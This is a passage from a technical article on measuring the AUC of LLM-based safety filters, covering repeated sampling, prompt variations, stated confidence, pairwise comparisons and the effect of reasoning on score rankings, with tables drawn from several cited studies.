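A majority vote uses only the middle row. As the number of replies grows, the majority converges on filter A's greedy label, and the AUC computed from it approaches 0.85 instead of 0.916. An evaluator who wants AUC should therefore store the count of yes replies. Where an interface accepts a token bias, threshold queries need fewer calls, since five per item recover filter A's full AUC of 0.916.

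### When repetition adds little

With deterministic decoding, every share is 0 or 1, so the AUC still equals balanced accuracy however many times the evaluator asks. In a typical use of repetition at temperature 0, *The Safety Operator* (2026) has a language model judge the safety of each response five times and takes the majority verdict. The stated purpose is to guard against server failures, malformed answers and small numerical differences between servers. The repetition makes the label more dependable but can't show which of two flagged responses is worse.

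Token scores near 0 or 1 have almost the same effect. Two items with log-odds of 6 and 9 would produce a "no" about once in 400 replies and once in 8,100, respectively, so even fifty replies will usually all be "yes" for both. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI allows, the log-odds fall to 3 and 4.5, and a "no" appears about once in 21 replies for the first item and once in 91 for the second. The AUC approached as the number of replies grows stays the same, but at high temperatures more replies will be neither "yes" nor "no".

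Two replies per item are enough to tell whether a few more will help. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proves that replacing a single reply with a majority vote of three changes accuracy by at most half the rate at which two replies disagree. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen2.5 7B's two replies disagreed on about 0.6% of items when it judged whether a sentence answered a question.

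That disagreement rate also limits a score based on the share of yes replies. Five replies can be mixed only if at least one differs from the one before it, so at most 4 × 0.6% = 2.4% of Qwen's items would get a score other than 0 or 1. The effect of repeated sampling also depends on temperature. In detecting duplicate questions, raising Llama 3.1 8B's temperature from 0.2 to 2 changed the effect of voting over five replies from −0.06 to +2.57 percentage points, although the accuracy of a single reply fell.

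*SafeLawBench* (2025) reports the same pattern for questions about safety and law. Majority voting improved the average accuracy of 18 of 20 models. The gain was largest for Vicuna 7B, whose answers varied most, and tiny for models with stable answers, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Token scores can rank items well even when repeated replies rarely disagree. An item with a token score of 0.98 gives five identical replies 90% of the time, so a few replies per item would miss most of the ranking that Gulati and Wunder found in scores close to 0 and 1.

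The closest measurement for safety filters comes from *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark that combines seven safety datasets, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. Models answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to pass it. Hu ranked each model's decisions by two measures of confidence, the token probability of the chosen answer and the agreement among five sampled answers.

Hu uses AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It is the error rate among the most confident decisions, averaged over every possible share of decisions kept. Lower is better, and ranking the decisions at random gives an AURC equal to the model's overall error rate.

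| Model | Random order | Agreement among five answers | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.136 | 0.115 | 0.048 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.173 | 0.163 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.255 | 0.232 | 0.137 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.246 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.464 | 0.427 | 0.300 |

Sampling five answers achieved only 11% to 24% of the improvement that token probabilities gave over a random order. These figures don't convert into AUC, because AURC evaluates how well decisions are ranked by their likelihood of being wrong, not how well items are ranked by harmfulness. They fit the explanation above. All six models were overconfident, and Hu had to divide their log-odds by 2.7 to 9.0 to calibrate them. Agreement among five answers is also a coarse measure, since the only possible splits are 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2.

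### Averaging over reasoning paths

If a model reasons before it answers, each sampled reply follows a different line of reasoning. The share of "yes" replies then approaches an average over all the paths r that the reasoning could take:

P(yes) = Σ P(r) × P(yes | r)

Suppose 70% of the model's reasoning paths for a message conclude that it is harmful, and each path ends in a nearly certain verdict. The token score at the end of any one path is close to 0 or 1, but the share of harmful verdicts approaches 0.7 as more paths are sampled. Repeated sampling therefore captures uncertainty that the token score from a single run misses.

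This matters for recent reasoning models that don't let users set the temperature. A classifier built on such a model takes each label from one random reasoning path, so the K = 1 formula applies to its labels, with P(yes) in place of the token score. The AUC computed from many samples measures the ranking by P(yes) that underlies those labels.

Sampled reasoning paths may rarely disagree. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) resampled the reasoning that a guard model writes out before its verdict. A majority vote over the samples changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. More inputs than that may have had mixed replies, because a 4–1 split usually leaves the verdict unchanged, but most were probably unanimous. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. According to Na, reasoning takes roughly a hundred sequential passes through the model per verdict, so ten samples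 would take about a thousand, compared with one pass for a token score without reasoning.

### Changing the instruction

An evaluator can also vary how strict the prompt is. One prompt might be "Answer yes only if you are certain that this message is harmful", and another "Answer yes if there is any chance that it is harmful". Chegini and colleagues tested certainty thresholds of this kind in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025). The evaluator can instead vary how much the policy covers, from violent crime alone to anything offensive. Each prompt gives one operating point on the test set, and several points joined look like an ROC curve.

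The true labels must stay fixed during such a sweep. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built for a different purpose, in which the labels change with the policy. Annotators sorted items into five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme. Under the strict policy everything above benign is unsafe, under the moderate policy low-severity items are also acceptable, and under the loose policy only the top two tiers are unsafe. Given a separate rubric for each policy, GPT-5 had F1 scores of 0.71, 0.78 and 0.71 on user prompts. These results can't form one ROC curve, because the true labels differ between policies.

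F1 isn't comparable across the three policies either. The share of unsafe items falls from 50% under the strict policy to 37.5% and 25% under the other two, so a filter that flags everything would get F1 scores of 0.67, 0.55 and 0.40. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.6667 under the strict policy, the same as flagging everything, even though Ding and colleagues had tuned its threshold for that policy.

Even changes that aren't meant to affect strictness can shift TPR and FPR substantially. Hu reworded the instruction for four models on three datasets and, separately, swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag". The table shows some of the results, with FPR before TPR.

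| Model and dataset | Original prompt | Reworded | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 0.97, 1.00 | 0.49, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard | 0.68, 0.79 | 0.45, 0.76 | 0.36, 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WildGuard | 0.12, 0.73 | 0.13, 0.70 | 0.06, 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, WildGuard | 0.25, 0.88 | 0.30, 0.93 | 0.06, 0.70 |
| OLMo 2 7B, Ethics | 0.03, 0.20 | 0.06, 0.50 | 0.73, 0.98 |

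XSTest contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, and rewording the instruction halved Llama's false alarms on them while barely lowering TPR. Gemma's results on WildGuard look more like a moving threshold, since TPR and FPR rise or fall together. But swapping the letters lowered Llama's FPR on WildGuard from 0.68 to 0.36 and raised its TPR from 0.79 to 0.88. A stricter threshold on the same score can't raise TPR, so the swap must have changed how the model ranked the items, unless the rise of nine items in a hundred was chance.

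More detailed instructions can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judges, made by combining ten models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge checked 600 answers to difficult questions against the correct answers. Moving from the shortest prompt to the longest barely changed accuracy, but the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, or about 21 errors per judge, so this shift involved only a few verdicts each.

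Wording had less visible effect in *Structuring Semantic Embeddings for Principle Evaluation* (2026), where different prompts for detecting toxicity gave weighted F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.918. But weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to their size, so it can hide changes in the smaller one. The paper's own classifier, for example, had a weighted F1 of 0.957 on toxic comments but an F1 of only 0.566 for the toxic class.

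### Testing for reversals

If several prompts act as thresholds on one score, a laxer prompt flags everything that a stricter one flags, so their decisions are nested. A reversal is an item that the strict prompt flags but the lax one passes.

Varying the policy easily produces reversals. A request for help pirating a film gets a "yes" if the question is whether the message involves a crime, and probably a "no" if the question is whether anyone could get hurt. Even if the second prompt flags more messages overall, it isn't a laxer version of the first. Certainty prompts are nested in principle, but the model processes each item afresh with the new wording, and the token scores of different items can move by different amounts.

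The evaluator tests for reversals by comparing the two prompts' decisions on each item. With deterministic decoding, a single reversal shows that the prompts are not thresholds on one score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report a switch rate, the share of items whose verdict changes with the design, but this is not enough to identify reversals because it counts changes in both directions.

If no pair of prompts has any reversals, the number of prompts that flag an item is a valid score. Thresholds on that count reproduce every prompt's decisions, and the area under the line joining the prompts' ROC points is the count's AUC. The count may still rank items differently from the original prompt's token score because, as with filters A and B, many rankings fit the same labels.

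Sampled replies complicate the test because chance alone produces some reversals. Suppose an item gets a "yes" with probability p under the strict prompt and q under the lax one, and q is at least p for every item. The chance of a reversal is p(1 − q), which is at most p(1 − p). Two replies to the strict prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected reversal rate is at most half the rate at which those replies differ. The same limit holds for the lax prompt. The evaluator can measure how often replies differ for each prompt by running it twice. If 3% of items are reversals and each prompt's two replies differ on 10% of items, chance could explain all the reversals. If the replies to either prompt differ on only 1%, chance is an unlikely explanation on a large test set.

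### The convex hull of several prompts

Points from prompts that fail this test can still be useful together. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett showed how to compare any mix of classifiers by drawing the convex hull of their operating points. The hull's upper edge runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), like a string stretched tightly over the points. A yes/no classifier contributes one point, and a classifier with scores contributes its whole ROC curve.

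Suppose a developer tests four prompts for the same filter, again with invented figures:

| Prompt | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of harm | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Original | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Any breach of the law | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Any chance of harm | 0.24 | 0.93 |

The hull passes through every point except the one for the prompt on breaches of the law. At that prompt's FPR of 0.20, the hull has a TPR of 0.89, above the prompt's 0.85, so no combination of costs and prevalence makes that prompt the best choice.

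To choose among the others, the developer calculates a slope:

slope = (cost of a false alarm × share of harmless items) / (cost of a miss × share of harmful items)

The best prompt is at the point where the hull changes from steeper than this slope to flatter. If 1% of messages are harmful and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 0.99 / (20 × 0.01) = 4.95. The hull has a slope of 18.3 before the "certain" prompt and 3.6 after it, so that prompt is best. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the slope is 0.99 and the original prompt is best.

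Provost and Fawcett also proved that a deployer can reach any point between two corners of the hull by choosing at random between the classifiers at those corners. To get an FPR of 0.05, the deployer would use the original prompt's answer for a random two-sevenths of messages and the "certain" prompt's answer for the rest. The TPR would be 0.55 + 2/7 × 0.25 = 0.62. This works whether or not the two prompts are nested.

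The area under this hull is 0.91. It measures the best trade-offs available from the whole set of prompts, including random mixtures of them. Adding a better prompt would increase this area but would not change the original prompt's AUC.

The difference can be large. In Hu's results for Llama on WildGuard, the hull of the three prompts has an area of 0.76, due entirely to the version with swapped letters. The original prompt's labels give an area of only 0.555, and its point lies far below the hull. Reporting 0.76 as the original classifier's AUC would attribute to it decisions made with a different prompt.

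The hull's area also tends to be too high, because the hull runs through the prompts that did best on the test set. Ten prompts with filter A's true rates would all have a true balanced accuracy of 0.85. If the developer tested each on its own sample of 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, the highest measured accuracy of the ten would average about 0.89. Using the same items for every prompt reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A developer can avoid it by choosing the prompts on one half of the data and measuring them on the other.

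### Voting over paraphrases

Instead of ordering prompts by strictness, the evaluator can write several paraphrases of the same question and use the share that get a "yes" as the score. With M paraphrases, the score has M + 1 levels, even if decoding is deterministic.

Rewording a prompt can reveal variation that repeating it misses. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open models on choosing the better of two answers. Repeating the prompt changed none of their verdicts on 100 pairs, but swapping the order of the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model. An item may therefore get a middling score because it is a borderline case of harm, or because the model is sensitive to some detail of the wording.

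Liu tested voting in which each call used a newly drawn wording. At a temperature of 2, three votes were 4.65 percentage points more accurate than one (95% interval 3.38 to 5.93) when Phi-4-mini judged whether sentences answered questions, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.22 points when judging whether questions were duplicates. The high temperature creates much of the disagreement that voting averages out, so these results don't show how much the varied wording contributed.

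The AUC computed from paraphrases measures the ensemble, which may rank items better than any single prompt in it. A deployer can use that ranking by running all M prompts on every message, which takes about M times the compute. If a filter runs only the original prompt, the ensemble's AUC estimates the performance of a different classifier.

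## Asking for a confidence number or a comparison

An evaluator can also ask the model how likely a message is to be harmful, or which of two messages is more harmful, instead of asking for a yes or no. Both methods work with any interface that returns text, but the resulting AUC measures performance with the new prompt and may not describe the original classifier.

### From a written number to a score

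Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChemATP*, computed AUC from stated probabilities because closed models' logits are not available. Their models predicted properties of molecules, such as whether a compound inhibits an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. Each reply contained a "yes" or "no" and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability of "yes", both inside labeled tags. The prompt required a number above 50 with a "yes" and below 50 with a "no". A program extracted the number from the confidence tags as the score.

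Anyone copying this method should count the replies that break that rule and the replies with no readable number. Failure rates vary. Hu had 2 failures in 8,388 replies, while Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, lost about 10% of replies in their worst combination of model and dataset.

Dropping failed replies can bias the AUC if they come mostly from difficult items. Wienholt and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason an earlier study favored written probabilities, while their study found the opposite. Their software forced every reply to be a number. If some replies still fail, the evaluator can compute the AUC twice, once with the failed items ranked as badly as possible and once with them ranked as well as possible.

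### Confidence in the harm or in the label

"How confident are you?" is an ambiguous question. For a harmless recipe, a model might answer "no" with 98% confidence, which means a 2% probability of harm. AUC for a safety filter needs the probability of harm. If c is the model's confidence in its label, the conversion is:

harm score = c if the label is "yes", and 1 − c if the label is "no"

Chen and colleagues use the same rule for token probabilities. If filter A reported confidence in its labels, its five scores, from 0.97 down to 0.02, would become 0.97, 0.70, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.98. Converting these to harm scores gives the original AUC of 0.916, but using them unconverted gives 0.287, because the 64 items that look safest then rank highest.

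An AUC well below 0.5 is a reason to check how stated confidence was converted to a score. In *ChemATP*, GPT-5-Nano averaged 0.366 when it answered directly, without reasoning or examples. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but a model that gave its confidence in a "no" answer instead could produce such a result.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a moderation model that writes a label, a probability and its reasoning, but the paper is ambiguous about what the probability refers to. The formula defines it as the probability of a violation, while the text describes it as the probability of the label. The two differ whenever the label is "no".

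Ratings, such as the 1-to-10 confidence Hu asked for, need a slightly different conversion because the middle of the scale doesn't necessarily mean even odds. The evaluator can score a "yes" as the rating itself and a "no" as the negative of the rating. This ranks items from a confident "yes" through a hesitant "yes" and a hesitant "no" to a confident "no", much like the radiologist's five-step scale in Hanley and McNeil's example.

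Most studies of stated confidence report an AUC for correctness rather than harm, which is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Filter A, which labels 170 items correctly and 30 incorrectly, has an AUC of 0.749 for correctness and 0.916 for harm. The published figures below are for correctness unless stated otherwise, so they are useful for comparing methods but don't show how well a filter would rank items by harm.

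### Why models reuse a few round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95.

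One likely cause is the text that models learn from. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people write numbers rounded to the nearest 5 or 10 more often than other numbers. Models also favor round numbers when they aren't stating confidence. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), 89% to 100% of the percentages that models allocated when giving investment advice without web search were multiples of 5. Developers also don't normally train models to state their confidence, as *ConfTuner* (2025) points out before proposing a way to do so.

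Greedy decoding adds to the problem by discarding the token probabilities. A model may give "95" a probability of 0.5 for one message and 0.9 for another, but it writes 95 both times. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) recovers some of this information by replacing each written digit with its average under the model's token probabilities, so that a tens digit split evenly between 8 and 9 counts as 8.5. On a set of movie reviews, this gave Qwen3-32B 630 distinct values instead of 8.

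That fix requires token probabilities, and an evaluator who has them can usually compute the token score from the original prompt. Without them, the evaluator can ask for the number several times at a temperature above zero and average the replies. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, averaging four samples cut the share of scores at the five most common values from 92% to 45% and raised the AUC from 0.661 to 0.678.

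A shorter scale may also help. Dai and Wang found that every model they tested separated right from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, using a measure that adjusts for task difficulty. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread out the answers, because the models kept writing numbers near the top.

### What ties do to the ROC curve

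Suppose filter A's model, asked for a probability of harm, writes 95 for everything in filter A's top two rows, 20 for the next two and 5 for the last.

| Stated probability | Harmful items | Harmless items | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 80 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 16 | 30 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 4 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The AUC is 0.892, only 0.024 lower than before. But the curve now runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.10, 0.80) instead of bending through (0.02, 0.50), because no threshold gives an FPR between 0 and 0.10. A deployer who can accept an FPR of 2% would have to flag a random fifth of the items marked 95, which catches 16% of the harmful ones. Filter A's token score catches 50% at the same FPR.

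Merdjanovska and colleagues found a gap like this in real data. When they rejected the least confident 23.6% of the movie-review labels, the rest were 97.9% accurate. At the next available threshold, they rejected 39.7% and the rest were 98.7% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy therefore had to reject another 16.1% of the labels.

If a model always states a confidence of 95, for example, every "yes" converts to a harm score of 0.95 and every "no" to 0.05, so the AUC again equals balanced accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. An evaluator should therefore report the number of distinct scores alongside the AUC.

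### How well written numbers rank answers

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested which scores could be used to decide whether software acts on an answer or sends it to a person. They used one small model, Gemma 2 2B, on 10,705 questions, nearly all about the content of a given passage. The last column of the table shows how many answers the software could accept with at least 90% of the accepted answers correct.

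| Score | AUC | Distinct values | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability of the answer | 0.80 | Many | 71.8% |
| Probability written in a separate call, after a reason | 0.72 | 13 | 0.5% |
| Probability written along with the answer | 0.57 | 8 | 0.0% |

The last two rows both use written probabilities from the same model, but only the last is close to chance, so the format matters a great deal. The scores written along with the answer were nearly useless for ranking because almost all of them were close to the model's overall accuracy. This also made them well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.07 between confidence and accuracy. A larger model might do better in either format.

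In Hu's benchmark of safety judgments, written confidence ratings were better calibrated than token probabilities for all six models, with an average calibration error of 0.11 compared with 0.20. A figure in the paper shows average confidence of 94% and accuracy of 74%, and describes the confidence as stated, but the numbers must come from token probabilities. Average calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 20 points here, and the error for written ratings was 0.11.

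Token probabilities still ranked each model's decisions better than written ratings did, as measured by AURC. But for five of the six models, the written ratings achieved 78% to 94% of the improvement over random order that token probabilities gave, far more than agreement among five sampled answers did. For the sixth, OLMo 2 7B, they achieved 22%. GPT-5.4 mini's interface did not provide token probabilities, so the written rating was the only confidence measure Hu could record for that model.

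Some recent results favor stated confidence. Across four classification datasets, Merdjanovska and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.661 for Qwen3-32B's stated confidence and 0.623 for the probability it assigned to its label. Three of the datasets had more than two classes, so the comparison may not carry over to yes/no filters.

Kim and Kang found one reason why studies disagree: whether stated confidence or token probability has the higher AUC can depend on the prompt in which the probability is read. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, and changed that prompt while keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed. The stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.702. The token probability averaged 0.568 when they read it after the bare question, and 0.757 when they read it in the prompt that had produced the answer. The choice of prompt is easier for a yes/no filter,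 because only the filter's own prompt gives the probabilities that determined its labels.

Stated confidence also reflects more than the token probabilities of the model's answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined activations just after the answer and found that these explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not account for. Stated confidence can therefore rank items differently from the token score, which may raise or lower AUC.

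### Picking the more harmful of two messages

In the other method, the model sees one harmful and one harmless message and picks the more harmful one. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice. In a typical hearing experiment, a listener hears two intervals of noise and says which one contained a faint tone.

In the 1960s the psychologist David Green proved that the share of correct choices in this task equals the area under the ROC curve for judging one item at a time. Signal detection theorists call this the area theorem. It assumes that each item has a score and that the observer picks the item with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

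The theorem follows from the pairwise interpretation of AUC, because a coin toss on a tied pair is right half the time, which matches the half credit AUC gives for ties. A model that used filter A's token scores would choose correctly in 91.6% of pairs on average.

An evaluator could therefore measure AUC by counting correct choices, without seeing any scores. But a language model may not choose by comparing two fixed scores.

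### Order, cycles and context

The order of the messages can affect the choice. Suppose filter A's model favors whichever message comes first by 1.5 units of log-odds. Order then decides 1,440 of the 10,000 pairs, including the 800 ties. The share correct is 0.970 if the harmful message always comes first and 0.826 if it always comes second. Running every pair in both orders gives 0.898. This removes most of the error, but the AUC is still 0.018 too low because each close pair now counts as half correct.

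*Will the Judge Flip?* found that real models can have strong order effects. The names of the options also matter. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the more common type of error changed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. To average out such preferences, an evaluator can assign the letters at random for each pair, as Plaud and colleagues did for single items.

Choices can also form cycles. A model might rank a threat above a slur because the threat is more dangerous, the slur above a phishing email because the slur is more offensive, and the phishing email above the threat because the email is more specific. No set of scores can produce all three choices. The share of correct choices is still a valid measure of how well the model compares messages, but it is no longer the area under an ROC curve, because there is no score to set a threshold on.

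A test that pairs only harmful with harmless messages can't reveal a cycle of three, since at least two of the three messages would belong to the same class. The shortest cycle it can reveal has four messages: harmful message 1 beats harmless message 1, which beats harmful message 2, which beats harmless message 2, which beats harmful message 1. Comparing some messages within the same class makes cycles easier to find.

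When a model compares two messages, each can affect how it judges the other. A question about getting rid of a neighbor's dog may seem more harmful next to a request for a bread recipe than next to a request for a bomb recipe. If the harmful and harmless messages come from different datasets, the model may also base its choice on differences in length or style that are unrelated to harm. The original filter classifies each message alone, so the share of pairs the model gets right could be higher or lower than the filter's AUC.

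### The standard error from sampled pairs

Asking about all 10,000 pairs is expensive, so an evaluator would normally take a sample. If each message appears in only one pair, the pairs are independent. With m pairs and a share correct of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / m)

For p = 0.916 and 100 pairs, this is 0.028, compared with about 0.020 from visible scores on the same 200 messages.

Reusing messages in more pairs helps, but the formula then gives a standard error that is too small. With 1,000 random pairs from the 200 messages, it gives 0.009. The true standard error can't fall below about 0.020, because the evaluator still has only 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages. A good approximation adds the two sources of variance:

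√(0.020² + p(1 − p) / m)

This gives a standard error of 0.024 for 400 pairs and 0.022 for 1,000. Beyond a few hundred pairs, new messages are more useful than new pairs of existing messages. The evaluator can estimate the standard error with a bootstrap that resamples messages and keeps all the comparisons for each one.

### Testing the new score against the original labels

An evaluator who wants to use either method to describe the original classifier should test whether some threshold on the new score reproduces its yes/no labels. The labels must come from the original prompt, run without any request for a number. Suppose filter A's model, asked for a probability of harm, gives these results:

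| Stated probability | Flagged by filter A | Passed by filter A | Agreement when this value or higher counts as "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 70 | 2 | 89% |
| 80 | 12 | 6 | 92% |
| 60 | 5 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 3 | 33 | 75% |
| 5 | 0 | 60 | 45% |

The best threshold is 80, which reproduces 184 of the 200 labels, or 92%. Labeling everything "no" would match 55%. If filter A's labels are deterministic, the 16 mismatches show that the labels don't come from thresholding the stated probability. If the filter samples its replies, the evaluator should run the original prompt twice and check whether the two sets of labels agree more than 92% of the time.

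Asking for a confidence number can change a model's answers. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), prompts with and without a request for confidence led to the same choice on only 73% of multiple-choice questions in African languages. When Alves and Vermeersch added a field for the score, accuracy barely changed on their main test but fell from 65.4% to 60.4% on six other datasets.

The evaluator can avoid this by collecting the original label first and asking for confidence in a separate call. If the evaluator then combines the two into a score that puts every "yes" above every "no", a threshold between the groups will reproduce every label. This agreement is guaranteed because the evaluator built the labels into the score, so it can't confirm the order within each group, which comes entirely from the confidence question.

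A first test of the comparisons needs no threshold. If the filter flagged one message of a pair and passed the other, any score behind its labels must rank the flagged message higher. Filter A labeled the two messages differently in 7,400 of its 10,000 pairs. In 200 of those, it flagged the harmless message and passed the harmful one, so a comparison based on its score would be wrong. If the model chooses correctly in those 200 pairs, it compares messages better than filter A ranks them, and its share of correct choices overstates filter A's AUC.

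The evaluator can score each of the 200 messages by comparing it with the same 20 reference messages and counting its wins. The evaluator can then test thresholds on that count, just as for stated probabilities. A deployer could score new messages the same way, but this would take 20 calls per message, or 40 to run each comparison in both orders.

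## What reasoning before the verdict does to the score

Most of the token scores described so far come from models that answer immediately. Many newer guard models write out their reasoning before stating a verdict. With an open model, an evaluator can still read the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the verdict position, but these probabilities no longer measure the same thing.

### Certainty about one line of reasoning

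The token score at the end of one reasoning path measures how certain the model is of its verdict given that path, not how often other paths would lead to the same verdict. If the reasoning ends with "so this message asks how to build a weapon", a "yes" is almost certain to follow, even if the case looked doubtful at first.

Suppose a version of filter A reasons before it answers, and each item's old score, from 0.97 down to 0.02, is now the share of its reasoning paths that end in "yes". Suppose also that every path ends with the filter assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to "yes". Ranking items by those shares would still give an AUC of 0.916. But a single run gives each item a score of 0 or 1, so the expected AUC is 0.790, the same as for one sampled label.

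The loss is greater at strict thresholds. At an FPR of 1%, a deployer who knew the shares could catch 25% of harmful items. A single run gives the top score to about 75% of harmful items and 17% of harmless ones. To keep the FPR within 1%, the deployer could flag only a random 6% of the items with the top score, which would catch 4.5% of harmful items.

As Na points out, TPR at a fixed FPR, like AUC, depends only on the ranking, so extreme scores alone don't lower it. Reasoning can lower it only by creating ties or changing the order of items.

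### The same models with reasoning on and off

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on two tasks. In the safety task, models judged prompts or responses from nine test sets, including ToxicChat and BeaverTails. In the hallucination task, they judged whether the documents supplied with a question supported the answer, using the six datasets of the HaluBench benchmark.

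The researchers used eleven models:

- five ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters
- three models that reason by default: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1
- three fine-tuned models: a Llama 3 8B trained on the GuardReasoner safety dataset, which includes written reasoning, and two Lynx models built to detect hallucinations

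With reasoning off, Chegini and colleagues added the start of a JSON answer after the prompt, stopping where the label would begin. They read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at that point and normalized them. With reasoning on, they let the model finish reasoning before adding the same text. For models that reason by default, they turned reasoning off by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block.

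The table shows some of the results, averaged over test sets in proportion to their size.

| Task and model | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | AUC, off | AUC, on | TPR at 1% FPR, off | TPR at 1% FPR, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 80.6% | 0.884 | 0.855 | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 0.872 | 0.858 | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 0.879 | 0.882 | 36.1% | 24.1% |
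| Hallucination, Lynx 8B | 71.9% | 83.0% | 0.843 | 0.876 | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 81.4% | 85.8% | 0.889 | 0.921 | 51.8% | 39.2% |

Not every model did both tasks, so there are 19 combinations of model and task. Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of them and lowered the average TPR at 1% FPR in all 19. The fine-tuned safety model still did worse with reasoning at an FPR of 5%, where it caught 46.0% of harmful items, compared with 62.6% without reasoning.

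The effect of reasoning on AUC depends on the task. Chegini and colleagues write that reasoning generally improves AUC, and their full results support this for hallucination detection, where AUC rose for 7 of 10 models. On the safety task, AUC fell for 7 of 9 models. Someone evaluating a safety filter therefore can't assume that the more accurate mode has the higher AUC.

Chegini and colleagues changed "can hurt recall" in the paper's subtitle to "hurts recall" when they published it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. The averages support the stronger wording, although reasoning helped on some test sets.

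### How false alarms become certain

Chegini and colleagues tracked how scores change during reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each token, adding the opening of the answer and reading the score. One harmless ToxicChat message started with a 9% probability of "unsafe" and ended at 99%. In both tasks, the average probability across all the harmless items that a model ended up flagging rose steadily and approached 100%.

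Some of that rise comes from selecting only items that the model finally flagged. A flagged item must end with a score above 0.5, so scores in a group selected this way will tend to rise from wherever they began. The selection doesn't explain why the scores end so close to 1.

The smooth average may also hide sudden changes. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked models' confidence in their final answer as they reasoned. In most cases, a single sentence took the model from no clear answer to its final one. Gemma 4 26B often reached its answer after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. If different items jump at different points, their average will rise gradually.

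Reasoning also corrects many false alarms. On the safety task, the ordinary Llama 3 8B flagged 1,095 harmless items without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these but flagged 63 new ones, leaving 453. Its accuracy still fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so it must have missed more harmful items. The remaining false alarms matter most at a strict threshold, because they can score as high as harmful items.

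The paper reports enough figures to estimate the size of the problem. If a model gave all the items it flagged the same score, a deployer would have to choose among them at random. TPR at 1% FPR would then be the model's ordinary TPR times 1%, divided by its ordinary FPR. The table compares this estimate with the actual results for QwQ-32B. CovidQA is a hallucination test set and the others are safety test sets.

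| Test set | TPR at 0.5, reasoning on | FPR at 0.5, reasoning on | TPR at 1% FPR if flagged items were tied | Actual TPR at 1% FPR, on | Actual TPR at 1% FPR, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 81.7% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 20.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 96.9% | 31.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 27.0% |
| WildGuard prompts | 87.7% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 51.6% |
| ToxicChat | 90.9% | 10.7% | 8.5% | 19.3% | 49.7% |
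| CovidQA | 92.0% | 2.4% | 38.3% | 70.6% | 26.6% |

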